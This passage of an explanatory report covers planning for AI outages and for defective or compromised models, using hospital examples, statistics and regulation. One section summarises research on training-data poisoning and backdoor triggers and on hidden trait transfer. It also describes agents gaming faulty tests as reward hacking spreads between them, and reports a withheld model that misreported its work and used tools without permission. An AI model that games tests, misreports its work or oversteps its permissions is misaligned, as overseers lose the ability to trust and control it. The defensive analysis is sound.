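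Working without AI can also harm patients if the AI improves care. In the Swedish trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. A radiology department could avoid this harm by having staff practise without AI on old mammograms with known outcomes, as pilots practise engine failures in a simulator.

### What stops when the AI does

Economists have used outages and bans to measure how much people depend on AI. Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 let them compare Italian programmers with those in other countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that the number of software releases by Italians on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the ban rose.

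Later papers disagree about which programmers the ban harmed. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended, while more experienced programmers saw no significant change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the team that wrote the first paper, reports that less experienced users briefly produced more. It counts anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, which includes people with six years on the site, so the two papers may describe different groups.

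The quick recovery is not very reassuring for planners. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few firms had reorganised their work around it, and people who evaded the ban kept using it. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a more lasting effect on share prices. Shares in Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in firms with less. But this measures what investors feared, and a month of share prices in one country can reflect many other things.

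Stock trading also falls when ChatGPT goes down. *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines outages in 2023, and Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market* reports that New York trading volume fell by about 6% across eight of them. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* finds a 5.6% fall among small investors. Neither figure is evidence of much harm, since an investor can usually trade an hour later. Cheng told Lee that one tool's outage needn't shut down the market because large institutions can use a competing tool. But on 3 September 2026 three of the competing tools were down at once, which left institutions with fewer alternatives.

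Wu's study is the most useful for planners, because it separates building software from running it. It covers people who write automated trading programs for Ethereum, a public blockchain where anyone can see both new programs and their trades. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of people releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level (95% interval 49% to 92%). It was still at 66% two days later, then rose to 123% the next day, as people apparently finished delayed work. Over the four days, releases were down about 15%. Programs already in use traded as normal.

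The study counts only 2,892 such programs in 768 days, or about four a day, and Wu can't see which traders use AI. The same people released other kinds of program at the usual rate during outages, which suggests that AI matters for trading code in particular, or that the drop is partly luck. Still, the pattern makes sense, because software that doesn't call a model keeps running during an outage, but people who use a model to write or change software slow down. Engineers who use a model to repair a failed service would slow down too.

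### Restarting without outside help

A power station needs electricity to run its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. After a total blackout there is none, so grid operators pay some stations to be able to restart without outside supply, which is called a "black start". A hydroelectric station might use a diesel generator to open its gates, then send power down one line to start a larger station. Operators connect customers in small blocks, because too much demand at once would stop the stations again. When separate areas are running steadily, operators join them. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids this way after their blackout of 28 April 2025, with help from France and Morocco, and most customers had power by the next morning.

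Internet companies can have the same circular problem. On 4 October 2021 a mistake during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from the internet for about six hours. By Facebook's account, the failure also disabled many of the tools that engineers needed to investigate it. The engineers had to go to the data centres in person, where strict security slowed them down. An AI provider could have the same problem if its engineers use its own model to read error logs and write fixes.

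Virtualization Review's *AI Can Be a Single Point of Failure for Lean SMB Teams* reports a warning from the analyst Greg Schulz about small IT departments that replace staff with AI. If only an AI assistant has the repair instructions, and the people who understood the system have left, nobody can fix the system while the assistant is down. The article recommends keeping instructions, settings and contact lists outside the AI, and practising repairs without it. This advice comes from one analyst at an event sponsored by a backup software company, but it takes little effort to follow.

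### Finding the loops and the restart order

The trace of what each service runs on won't reveal these loops, because the repair tools are not part of the service. Planners need a second list, showing what people need in order to restart each item, including passwords, documents and access to buildings. For the imaginary hospital it might look like this:

| Item | What people need to restart it |
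|---|---|
| Printed instructions and phone list | Nothing |
| Network | Printed instructions |
| Login system | Network |
| Gateway | Login system and AI repair assistant |
| AI repair assistant | Gateway |
| Prescription checker | Gateway |

Planners can find circular dependencies by listing what each service needs in order to restart. They cross out every item that needs nothing else, then repeatedly cross out items that need only those already crossed out. Any items left are in a loop or depend on one. For example, planners might cross out the instructions, then the network, then the login system, leaving the gateway, the assistant and the prescription checker. Engineers need the assistant to repair the gateway because only the assistant has the gateway's settings, but the assistant reaches its model through the gateway. The prescription checker can't be restored until both work.

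Printing the gateway's settings breaks the circular dependency. The gateway then needs only the login system and the instructions, and the other two items can start after it. The order in which items are crossed out is also the restart order.

Some dependency loops run between companies. One provider's engineers might use a rival's coding tool while the rival's engineers use theirs, and neither company's customers could see this. A buyer can ask whether the provider's engineers could restore the service without any AI, including a competitor's, and when they last tried. A regulator could go further and set a target for restoring service, as Britain has done for its electricity grid. From the end of 2026, the grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all of it within five days.

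Once the model is working again, the hospital should update its records before turning on anything that reads them. If staff have written three days of prescriptions on paper, those drugs will be missing from the records, and the checker may approve a dangerous combination. Prescription checks can restart when the records are complete, followed by telephone advice and then letters. The checker can also check the 600 less urgent prescriptions that only the fixed-rule program screened. If it flags the usual 15%, pharmacists will have 90 to review, which is less than eight hours' work.

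Services should restore AI agents last. The agents' unfinished tasks date from before the outage, and staff may since have rebooked an appointment or changed a prescription. It is safer to cancel those tasks and have the agents start again from the updated records.

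## Detecting and containing a defective or compromised model

Backup models and manual procedures help only if someone notices that the AI has failed. Failover starts when test requests go unanswered, but a defective or compromised model keeps answering them. A hospital could therefore follow its outage plan and still send thousands of prescriptions through a faulty AI checker.

### Why nobody notices

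A second model may not reveal the fault, because models often give the same wrong answers. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, points out that when several models fail in the same way, their agreement looks to an operator like successful checking. It advises treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases as a possible warning sign.

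Providers can also mistake a defect for ordinary variation, since a healthy model gives some bad answers every day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic initially made this mistake with the Claude faults of August 2025. The status notice for one of these faults, quoted by Willison (2025), gives the dates, 26 August to 5 September, but describes its scope only as "some" requests to two models. Customers could not have told from this notice which of their answers to distrust.

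Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three separate changes and says the company had resolved them all by 20 April. Customers who called the same models from their own software through the API were unaffected. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's own checks missed the faults because its staff were using different builds from the public, one bug appeared only when users returned to an old session, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

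A drop of three percentage points is hard to detect. If a healthy model passes 90% of a set of tasks, testers need to run about 1,800 tasks before a change and another 1,800 after it to have a good chance of noticing a fall to 87%. Using the same tasks both times reduces the number needed. Customers sometimes have better data than these tests provide. Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files and found that Claude had begun editing code before researching it properly. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those Laurenzo found.

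### How one flaw reaches many users

A faulty update spreads a defect fastest, because the provider changes one system and the change reaches every customer. Compromised delivery software, as in the LiteLLM case, can reach the users of many models even if all the models are sound. Flaws that enter during training spread more slowly but are harder to remove.

Developers collect much of their training text from public websites, where an attacker may be able to plant documents. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models harder to corrupt. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600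 million to 13 billion parameters. The planted documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. Such hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested when 250 documents were planted, but 100 were too few. For the largest model, 250 documents were about one part in 600,000 of the training text. The models wrote normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test would not have found anything wrong.

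Although the study shows that a model's size alone does not protect it, it doesn't follow that anyone could corrupt a current model with 250 web pages. The largest model in the study was small by today's standards, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Producing gibberish is also simpler than, say, approving one attacker's payments.

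Adding clean data can make the problem worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written the lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests that didn't mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

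Their explanation is that Michael and number lists always appear together in the first set, so the model links German with number lists and doesn't use it in conversation. The ordinary lists break that link, leaving Michael as the only clue for when to use German. Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect with a more worrying behaviour when they trained a model on examples of gaming a test, all under one unusual instruction. Under that instruction, the model gave harmful answers 6.7% of the time, and adding clean examples raised this to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate barely changed.

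A developer that buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could approve every batch and still create a backdoor by combining them. The evidence for this so far comes from two small language models and a simple image classifier, using poisoned data that the researchers made. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data mixed in made little difference, so neither study supports relying on clean data to dilute poisoned data as a defence.

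Developers also train models on the output of other models, which can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) used a model trained to write insecure code to generate plain lists of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a second model on the rest. About 10% of the second model's answers to harmless questions were harmful, roughly ten times the rate for models trained on numbers from a well-behaved source. The effect appeared only when the first and second models came from the same base model or from closely matched ones.

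Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) partly passed on a backdoor in the same way. The first model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and the second did so 23.5% of the time. But *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a different backdoor, which made a model refuse requests, did not pass through unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they retrained the whole model instead of adding a small set of adjustments, the cheaper method used in most of these experiments. Clarke and colleagues did see some transfer when they retrained a whole model, but in most runs it faded as training went on.

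Hidden traits therefore seem able to pass from one model to another, but not reliably. For a planner tracing dependencies, a shared base model is the link to look for, because two products built on the same base might share a hidden trait. A model trained on an unrelated model's output is more likely to copy only the mistakes visible in the text.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Flaws can also spread after release, when AI agents read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that every correct program failed. Vaid told the agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

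Agents working in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions, in which a program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures come from live teams, and some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would exaggerate the difference. Another of Vaid's 17 experiments avoids this weakness by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained. With one accepted cheat on record instead of none, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for the main test model. GPT-4.1's share went up from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose less, from 17% to 58%. The 44% is probably so high because the agents knew that any code passing the tests would be accepted.

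Agents often cheated even after earlier cheats had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated. In another, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat cut cheating only from 96% to 68%. Timing mattered more. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed it as accepted.

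New agents were less affected by earlier cheating. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Starting new agents after an incident is therefore better than correcting the old ones. Vaid also recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The study did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record stops cheating from spreading.

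Agents in other settings may not behave this way. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A team that mixes models might contain the spread better, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's.

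### What staged release would have changed in July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches customers' computers for signs of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file describing new attack techniques, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the faulty file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected ones ran critical services.

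CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why the company's checks missed the fault. The new type of file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The program that checked files before release also expected 21, so it approved the file. Four earlier files had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the software never tried to read it. The company's 12 automated test cases also accepted any value there, so neither the tests nor the earlier files showed what would happen when the software did try to read it.

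CrowdStrike already released its main software in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent files of this type to everyone at once, so a hospital that had chosen to stay a version behind could still have crashed.

Staged release would have worked well here because the failure was immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of these computers and waited half an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Withdrawing the file quickly was much less useful because it couldn't restart computers that had already crashed, and technicians had to repair many by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% to be back online. CrowdStrike has since added release stages with a waiting period between them, and lets customers decide when to take these files. But a customer who waits a day for an update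 against new attacks is unprotected against them for that day.

An AI defect may be much less obvious than a crash. Suppose an update makes a prescription checker give one harmful answer in 1,000, and the provider first releases it to 20 hospitals that each check 400 prescriptions a day. The update would cause about eight harmful answers a day. If staff caught a quarter of them, the hospitals would together report two a day, but each hospital would see only about one every ten days. Only someone who collected all the reports would notice a pattern. Staged release also gives false reassurance about a backdoor if nobody in the first group happens to use the trigger.

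The first stage can be the developer's own testing. CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done, and that it sometimes pushed ahead with a task or used outside tools without asking permission. The release process worked in this case, at least for faults that OpenAI was looking for.

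### Containment step by step

A customer can take the first five of these steps before anything goes wrong and the last three once it suspects a fault:

1. Release to a small group first. Try each new version on one ward for two weeks before the rest of the hospital gets it.
2. Keep versions fixed. Ask for a dated version that the provider won't change without notice, and record the version beside every answer.
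3. Run known-answer checks. Mix invented patients with known correct answers into each day's work.
4. Compare with an unlike system, such as a fixed-rule program, and track how often the two disagree.
5. Limit what each agent may do. Let it draft changes to a record, for example, but require a person to approve any that could harm a patient.
6. Isolate the suspect model. Remove its access to records and other systems, and save its logs and any notes it shared with other agents.
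7. Roll back to a version from before the fault, and run the known-answer checks on that version before relying on it.
8. Review the decisions the model has already influenced, starting with those that could still hurt someone.

Using a fixed model version doesn't protect a customer from faults in the systems that run it. The Claude faults of August 2025 were in the infrastructure that ran the models, so a customer with a fixed version could still have received worse answers. Providers also retire old versions eventually, which limits how long a customer can wait before switching to a newer one.

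Known-answer checks work best with tasks that a healthy model always gets right, because then a single failure is evidence of a fault. If a fault spoils 1% of answers at random, 50 checks a day have a 39% chance of catching it on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. If the fault affects only one class of drug, the checks will miss it unless they include that class, much as CrowdStrike's 12 test cases missed the 21st field. They will probably miss a backdoor too, because the testers don't know the trigger.

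The model can be compared with a fixed-rule program on every real prescription. If the two normally disagree on about 8 of 400 prescriptions a day, chance alone would produce more than 16 disagreements on fewer than one day in 200. A day with 20 disagreements is therefore worth investigating, even if nobody has complained.

Limits on agents have to come from separate software. Every agent in Vaid's experiments had instructions not to cheat, and GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was that it didn't stop to ask. If a program blocks an agent after 20 changes in an hour, a faulty agent can make at most 20 bad changes in that hour, whatever its instructions were, and people have time to notice.

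Rolling back to an earlier version works against a bad update but may fail against a compromise. A backdoor from the training data may be in every version of a model, and possibly in other models built on the same base, so a hospital using the model would need to switch to an unrelated system. If attackers got in through the software used to deliver the model, the hospital also has to replace the passwords they stole, because reinstalling the old version doesn't cancel them.

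Reviewing past decisions can be the largest job. Checking a month of prescriptions by hand would take the imaginary hospital 1,000 hours, but it could first run all 12,000 through an unrelated model and have pharmacists check those on which the two models differ. If they differ on 5%, the pharmacists would have 600 prescriptions to check, which would take 50 hours. This would miss errors that both models make, so the pharmacists should also check a random sample of the prescriptions on which the models agree. The hospital can do this only if it has kept the original inputs and recorded which model version handled each one.

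### Deciding whether to switch off a suspect model

Sometimes it is unclear whether a model is defective or compromised, and an essential service such as a hospital needs it. Switching the model off means working by hand, which does some harm even if the hospital has prepared for it, but leaving it on may do far more harm or none.

Say the hospital's pharmacists need two days to find out whether the prescription checker is defective. The table gives invented figures for the number of patients harmed in that time, beyond the number with a healthy checker:

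| Choice for the two days | Checker is sound | Checker is defective |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it on | 0 | 40 |
| Leave it on, and have pharmacists check all high-risk drugs | 2 | 10 |
| Switch it off | 4 | 4 |

Switching the checker off because of a false alarm harms four patients. If the checker is defective, delay harms 40, which is 36 more than acting at once. The middle option harms two patients because it takes pharmacists away from the wards, but it prevents four-fifths of the harm from a defective checker.

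If p is the probability that the checker is defective, the expected number of patients harmed is 40p for leaving it on, 2 + 8p for the extra checks and 4 for switching it off. Leaving it on is best when p is below about 6%, the extra checks are best between 6% and 25%, and switching it off is best above 25%. If the hospital had no middle option, it should switch the checker off at 10%. It doesn't need to think a defect is likely before acting, because leaving a defective checker on harms far more patients than switching off a sound one.

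The hospital can estimate p from its record of alarms. Assume that a serious defect begins about once in two years, that the daily checks catch 90% of defects on the first day, and that they raise a false alarm on 1% of healthy days. On any given day, the chance of a real alarm is 0.9/730, or about 0.12%, compared with about 1% for a false one. So after one alarm

p ≈ 0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 11%

This justifies the extra checks but not switching the checker off. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, p rises to about 92%, and the hospital should switch the checker off. The second alarm is much weaker evidence if both checks could be wrong for the same reason, such as an out-of-date list of drugs.

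Switching off the checker does more harm if every hospital in the region switches off the same one, because none of them can then help the others. If that raises the harm at each hospital from four patients to eight, switching off is better than adding checks only when p is above 75%, instead of 25%. When p is between 25% and 75%, each hospital would therefore have to keep using a model that it would have switched off if its neighbours had chosen a different one. A regional authority could reduce the problem by having some hospitals switch off first while the others add checks and lend them staff.

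A compromised model changes the calculation again, because an attacker can choose to do much more damage than an accidental defect would. If the 40 in the table became 400 and the extra checks still caught four-fifths of the errors, switching off would be best whenever p was above 2.5%. But an attacker who knows this could fake an alarm to make hospitals shut down a healthy system, so at least one of the checks should run on equipment that an intruder in the AI system can't reach.

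Real figures will be much less certain than these, and staff can't work them out for the first time during an incident. The hospital should agree on rough thresholds beforehand and give someone on every shift the authority to act on them. The provider can help diagnose the fault, but it can't judge how much harm a shutdown would do on the wards, and it has a commercial reason to keep the service running. A decision to leave a suspect model on should expire after a set time, perhaps 12 hours, so that someone has to review new evidence and decide again.

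## Exercises, supervision and insurance

Even if every hospital in a region plans sensibly for itself, the region can still be exposed to a shared failure, because each hospital has little reason to consider its neighbours when it chooses a model. Exercises let organisations test how well their separate plans work together before a real failure. Regulators and insurers can go further by changing what each user or provider has to test, disclose or pay for.

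### Why everyone chooses the same model

Suppose nine of a region's ten hospitals use the same prescription checker, and the tenth is deciding whether to join them. The popular checker would save it £20,000 a year compared with the next best. But if it joins, no hospital in the region will be able to take patients when the checker fails, which would cost each of the other nine an average of £5,000 a year. Their combined loss of £45,000 is more than the tenth hospital would save, but none of it comes out of that hospital's budget, so it chooses the popular checker. Economists call such a cost an externality.

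Spending on security has the same problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, model it in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* and find that users whose failures can spread to one another spend too little on prevention. The further a failure can spread, the larger the shortfall. They also argue that monitoring can't replace limits on shared dependence. This stronger claim relies on the assumption that no review can stop an irreversible action. That may not be true in a hospital where a pharmacist must approve each change before it takes effect.

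Sharing a system can make everyone worse off even if it never breaks down. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model of two employers who hire from the same pool of applicants.

Here is a small example. Two hospitals each want one pharmacist, and three people apply, two of them good and one unsuitable. The hospitals choose in random order, and each hires the highest person on its ranking who is still available. A hospital can rank the applicants with its own interview panel or with an algorithm that both hospitals can buy. The two panels make their mistakes independently, whereas the algorithm gives both hospitals the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than either panel:

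| Where the unsuitable applicant is ranked | Panel | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 10% |
| Second | 40% | 45% |
| Last | 40% | 45% |

If both hospitals use the algorithm, the one that chooses first makes a bad hire 10% of the time. The other hires the next applicant on the same list, who is the unsuitable one 45% of the time. The average rate of bad hires is 27.5%.

If both hospitals use panels, the one that chooses first makes a bad hire 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, one good applicant and the unsuitable one remain. The second hospital's panel has its own ranking, which puts the unsuitable applicant above the good one in 40% of these cases, so the second hospital makes a bad hire in 32% of all cases. The average for the two hospitals is 26%.

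These are one hospital's chances of a bad hire for each combination:

| This hospital uses | Other hospital uses a panel | Other hospital uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 26% | 28% |
| Algorithm | 18% | 27.5% |

The algorithm is the better choice for each hospital, whatever the other does, so both buy it. They then make more bad hires than if they had both kept their panels.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can happen under several standard models of error. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each employer would choose even though it leaves the two worse off together. A good enough algorithm avoids the problem. In the example, sharing the algorithm works better than using two panels once it ranks the unsuitable applicant first less than 4% of the time, provided it still ranks that applicant second and last equally often in the remaining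 cases.

The result also depends on competition, because two hospitals can't hire the same person. They don't compete when they check their own patients' prescriptions, so the argument against sharing a model for that task depends on failures that affect both hospitals at once.

### People whom every system rejects

Sharing a model also changes who is harmed by mistakes. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.8% of suitable applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers all use one system with the same error rate, the total number of wrong rejections doesn't change, but 20% of suitable applicants are rejected by all three because the system rejects the same people each time.

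Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), measured this by dividing J by the value it would have if the systems failed independently. In the example, the ratio is 25. They found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Their results for systems built on the same foundation model were mixed and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to each task. A shared foundation model is therefore a good reason to measure J, but it doesn't show that J is high.

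A follow-up by Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), examined commercial services that classify text, speech and images. In each of the 11 datasets, every service got some of the same inputs wrong. Individual services improved over the years, but this rarely reduced the share of inputs that all of them got wrong. Some of those inputs may be hard, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument would predict, so the finding doesn't prove that the services share components. Still, people who get a wrong result from one service can't count on a better one from a rival, and may need a person to review their case.

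### The American exercise and the real storm

In a tabletop exercise, participants receive news of an imaginary crisis in stages and explain what they would do. NASA's *Space Weather Tabletop Exercise After-Action Report* describes an exercise held on 8–9 May 2024, the first in the United States to follow a solar storm from eruption to recovery. More than 35 departments and agencies took part. Federal officials met in Maryland and local officials in Denver, so they had to pass information between two sites as they would in a real storm.

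The story began in January 2028, with two astronauts on the Moon, and had four modules:

| Module | Time covered | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| Solar drivers | 46 hours | Two eruptions send clouds of material towards Earth, and one agency wrongly suspects a cyberattack |
| Geomagnetic storm | 6 hours | The first cloud arrives, communications fail, officials contradict one another, and Denver's region sends electricity to the Pacific Northwest |
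| Intensifying storm | 11 hours | The second cloud arrives and Denver loses power |
| Response and recovery | 4 days | Engineers find damage to a transformer that serves Denver's airport, and two satellites are about to collide |

The most practical of the organisers' six main findings was that people without scientific training couldn't tell from the official warnings what would happen to power or communications. Emergency managers said they would rather have more information, even if it was less certain. But when the second cloud arrived, the amount of information began to overwhelm participants at both sites.

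The organisers also found that the country had no detailed plan naming who would make the final decision about which places got scarce equipment. Under a 2019 federal document, agencies were supposed to assess their own vulnerability to space weather, but very few had done so. The organisers called for better forecasts, public education and more joint exercises. They said one of the exercises should be classified, because a solar storm can look like a cyberattack and satellite companies don't have to report when they lose control of a satellite.

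In feedback forms, everyone agreed that the exercise had generated important dialogue, and 93% agreed that it had improved coordination. An average of 43 people filled in each form. These answers show that participants valued the exercise, but not that they would make better decisions in a storm. The organisers also chose to leave out private companies and foreign governments, although companies run much of the American grid and many of the satellites.

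A real storm then interrupted the exercise. On the second day, American forecasters issued their first severe storm watch in almost two decades, and key participants had to divide their time between the exercise and the real storm. The Space Weather Prediction Center's *After Action Report of the 2024 Space Weather Simulation Exercise* (2025) dates the real storm to 10–11 May.

The exercise seems to have helped with communication. Forecasters and emergency managers quickly rewrote a daily briefing to describe the storm's likely effects instead of its causes, and held calls to share updates. The State Department sent the forecasts to more than 260 embassies and consulates. But the storm did little damage, so nobody had to allocate spare transformers.

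### Designing an exercise for AI

An AI exercise could use a similar structure, but it would have to include the AI providers and their suppliers. Only they know which data centres and components they share, and they would decide whose requests to refuse in an outage. The hospitals, an ambulance service, a neighbouring region and a regulator should also take part.

| Stage | News that participants receive | Decision to test | What to measure |
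|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear signs | One hospital finds three wrong doses, while the provider's status page shows no problem | Whom should the hospital tell? | Time until other users of the model know |
| One model lost | The provider withdraws the model and its customers switch to a rival | Which work goes first? | Share of urgent prescriptions checked within ten minutes |
| Wider crisis | The rival refuses most requests, a flood brings in more patients, and a rumour blames hackers | Who gets the spare staff and capacity? | Time until a named person decides |
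| Recovery | The model returns, but three days of records are on paper | What should restart, and which past decisions need review? | Share of planted errors that staff find |

The neighbouring region matters because, in the American exercise, Denver's region sent power elsewhere early in the scenario and needed it back when its own equipment failed. Similarly, hospitals that lend pharmacists on the first day of an AI outage could be short of them on the third.

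Each participant should receive only the information they would have in a real incident. If the organisers announce that a model is defective, participants don't have to work that out themselves, which is the hardest part. Some runs should be false alarms, with a penalty for switching off a healthy model, or participants will learn that shutting everything down is always right. The organisers could also send half the senior staff away midway through, as partly happened in the real storm in 2024.

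A hospital needs live tests as well as discussions, because talking through a plan can't show whether a backup model accepts the hospital's requests or whether staff can find the paper forms. For example, it could turn off the AI on one ward for an hour on a quiet day, with extra staff ready to help. Someone should be responsible for fixing each problem that the exercise reveals, and the hospital should repeat the same measurements within a year. Otherwise the recommendations may have as little effect as the 2019 instruction to American agencies.

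In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry for a four-hour exercise about a security incident in an AI system, and it held another that September. In Britain, a joint group of financial firms and authorities has published two scenarios that firms can use to test themselves against attackers with new AI technology. These exercises and scenarios are good preparation for security breaches, but they are less useful for practising how to respond to an accidental defect or the loss of several providers at once.

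### What supervisors require

British financial firms already have to identify their most important services and set a maximum tolerable disruption for each. They must list what each service depends on and show that they could stay within that maximum in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, explains that these rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology.

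Shelby's main criticism is that a limit on hours of downtime doesn't catch silent errors. A firm should also decide in advance how inaccurate a model must become before the service counts as failed. A hospital, for example, could set one limit of six hours without the prescription checker and another of five unsafe approvals in a day.

A bank can't force a large supplier to run tests, so Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties, suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. The Treasury designated four cloud companies in July 2026. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reports that the Treasury added five suppliers of financial software, data and payment services in November. Designated companies must test the services that matter most to the financial system, report serious incidents and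 give regulators an assessment of their own resilience.

None of the nine is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Oversight also applies only to particular services, so designating Google's or Microsoft's cloud business doesn't automatically cover the AI models it sells.

Maddock-Jones reports in *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets* that Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted faster action and warned that the authorities' approach exposed the public to "potentially serious harm". The committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to show how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI. It also asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. By late November the Treasury had designated only cloud companies.

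In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, agreed that stress tests are valuable but didn't promise a separate one for AI. The Bank is instead studying AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, and working to add AI to its cyber and operational tests. It is also working on simulations of when AI trading agents might all buy or sell together. Breeden wrote that an AI provider could become a critical third party if its failure would threaten financial stability.

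Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to report serious technology incidents, test their systems and keep a register of their technology contracts. European supervisors also oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list of these suppliers, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the largest cloud providers but no specialist AI developer.

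The EU's AI Act applies directly to AI developers. Those with the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents. Under a provisional deal in May 2026, most of the rules for high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act deals mainly with whether a system is safe and fair. It mentions backup plans as one way to make a high-risk system robust, but a provider could comply without the spare capacity to take over a rival's customers.

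The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from the largest economies. Its 2024 report on AI named dependence on a few suppliers as a possible threat to the financial system, and its October 2025 report covered how authorities could monitor that dependence. Breeden writes that the board has made sound practices for financial firms' use of AI a priority for 2026. The board cannot require firms to follow these practices.

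| Rules | Who has duties | What they must disclose or test | Specialist AI developers included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience | Financial firms | Dependencies of important services, and tests of severe disruption | Only indirectly, as suppliers |
| UK critical third parties | Nine designated suppliers | Tests of key services, incidents and self-assessments | Not yet |
| EU DORA | Financial firms and designated suppliers | Technology contracts, incidents and system tests | Not on the first list |
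| EU AI Act | Developers and users of AI | Model tests, serious risks and incidents | Yes |
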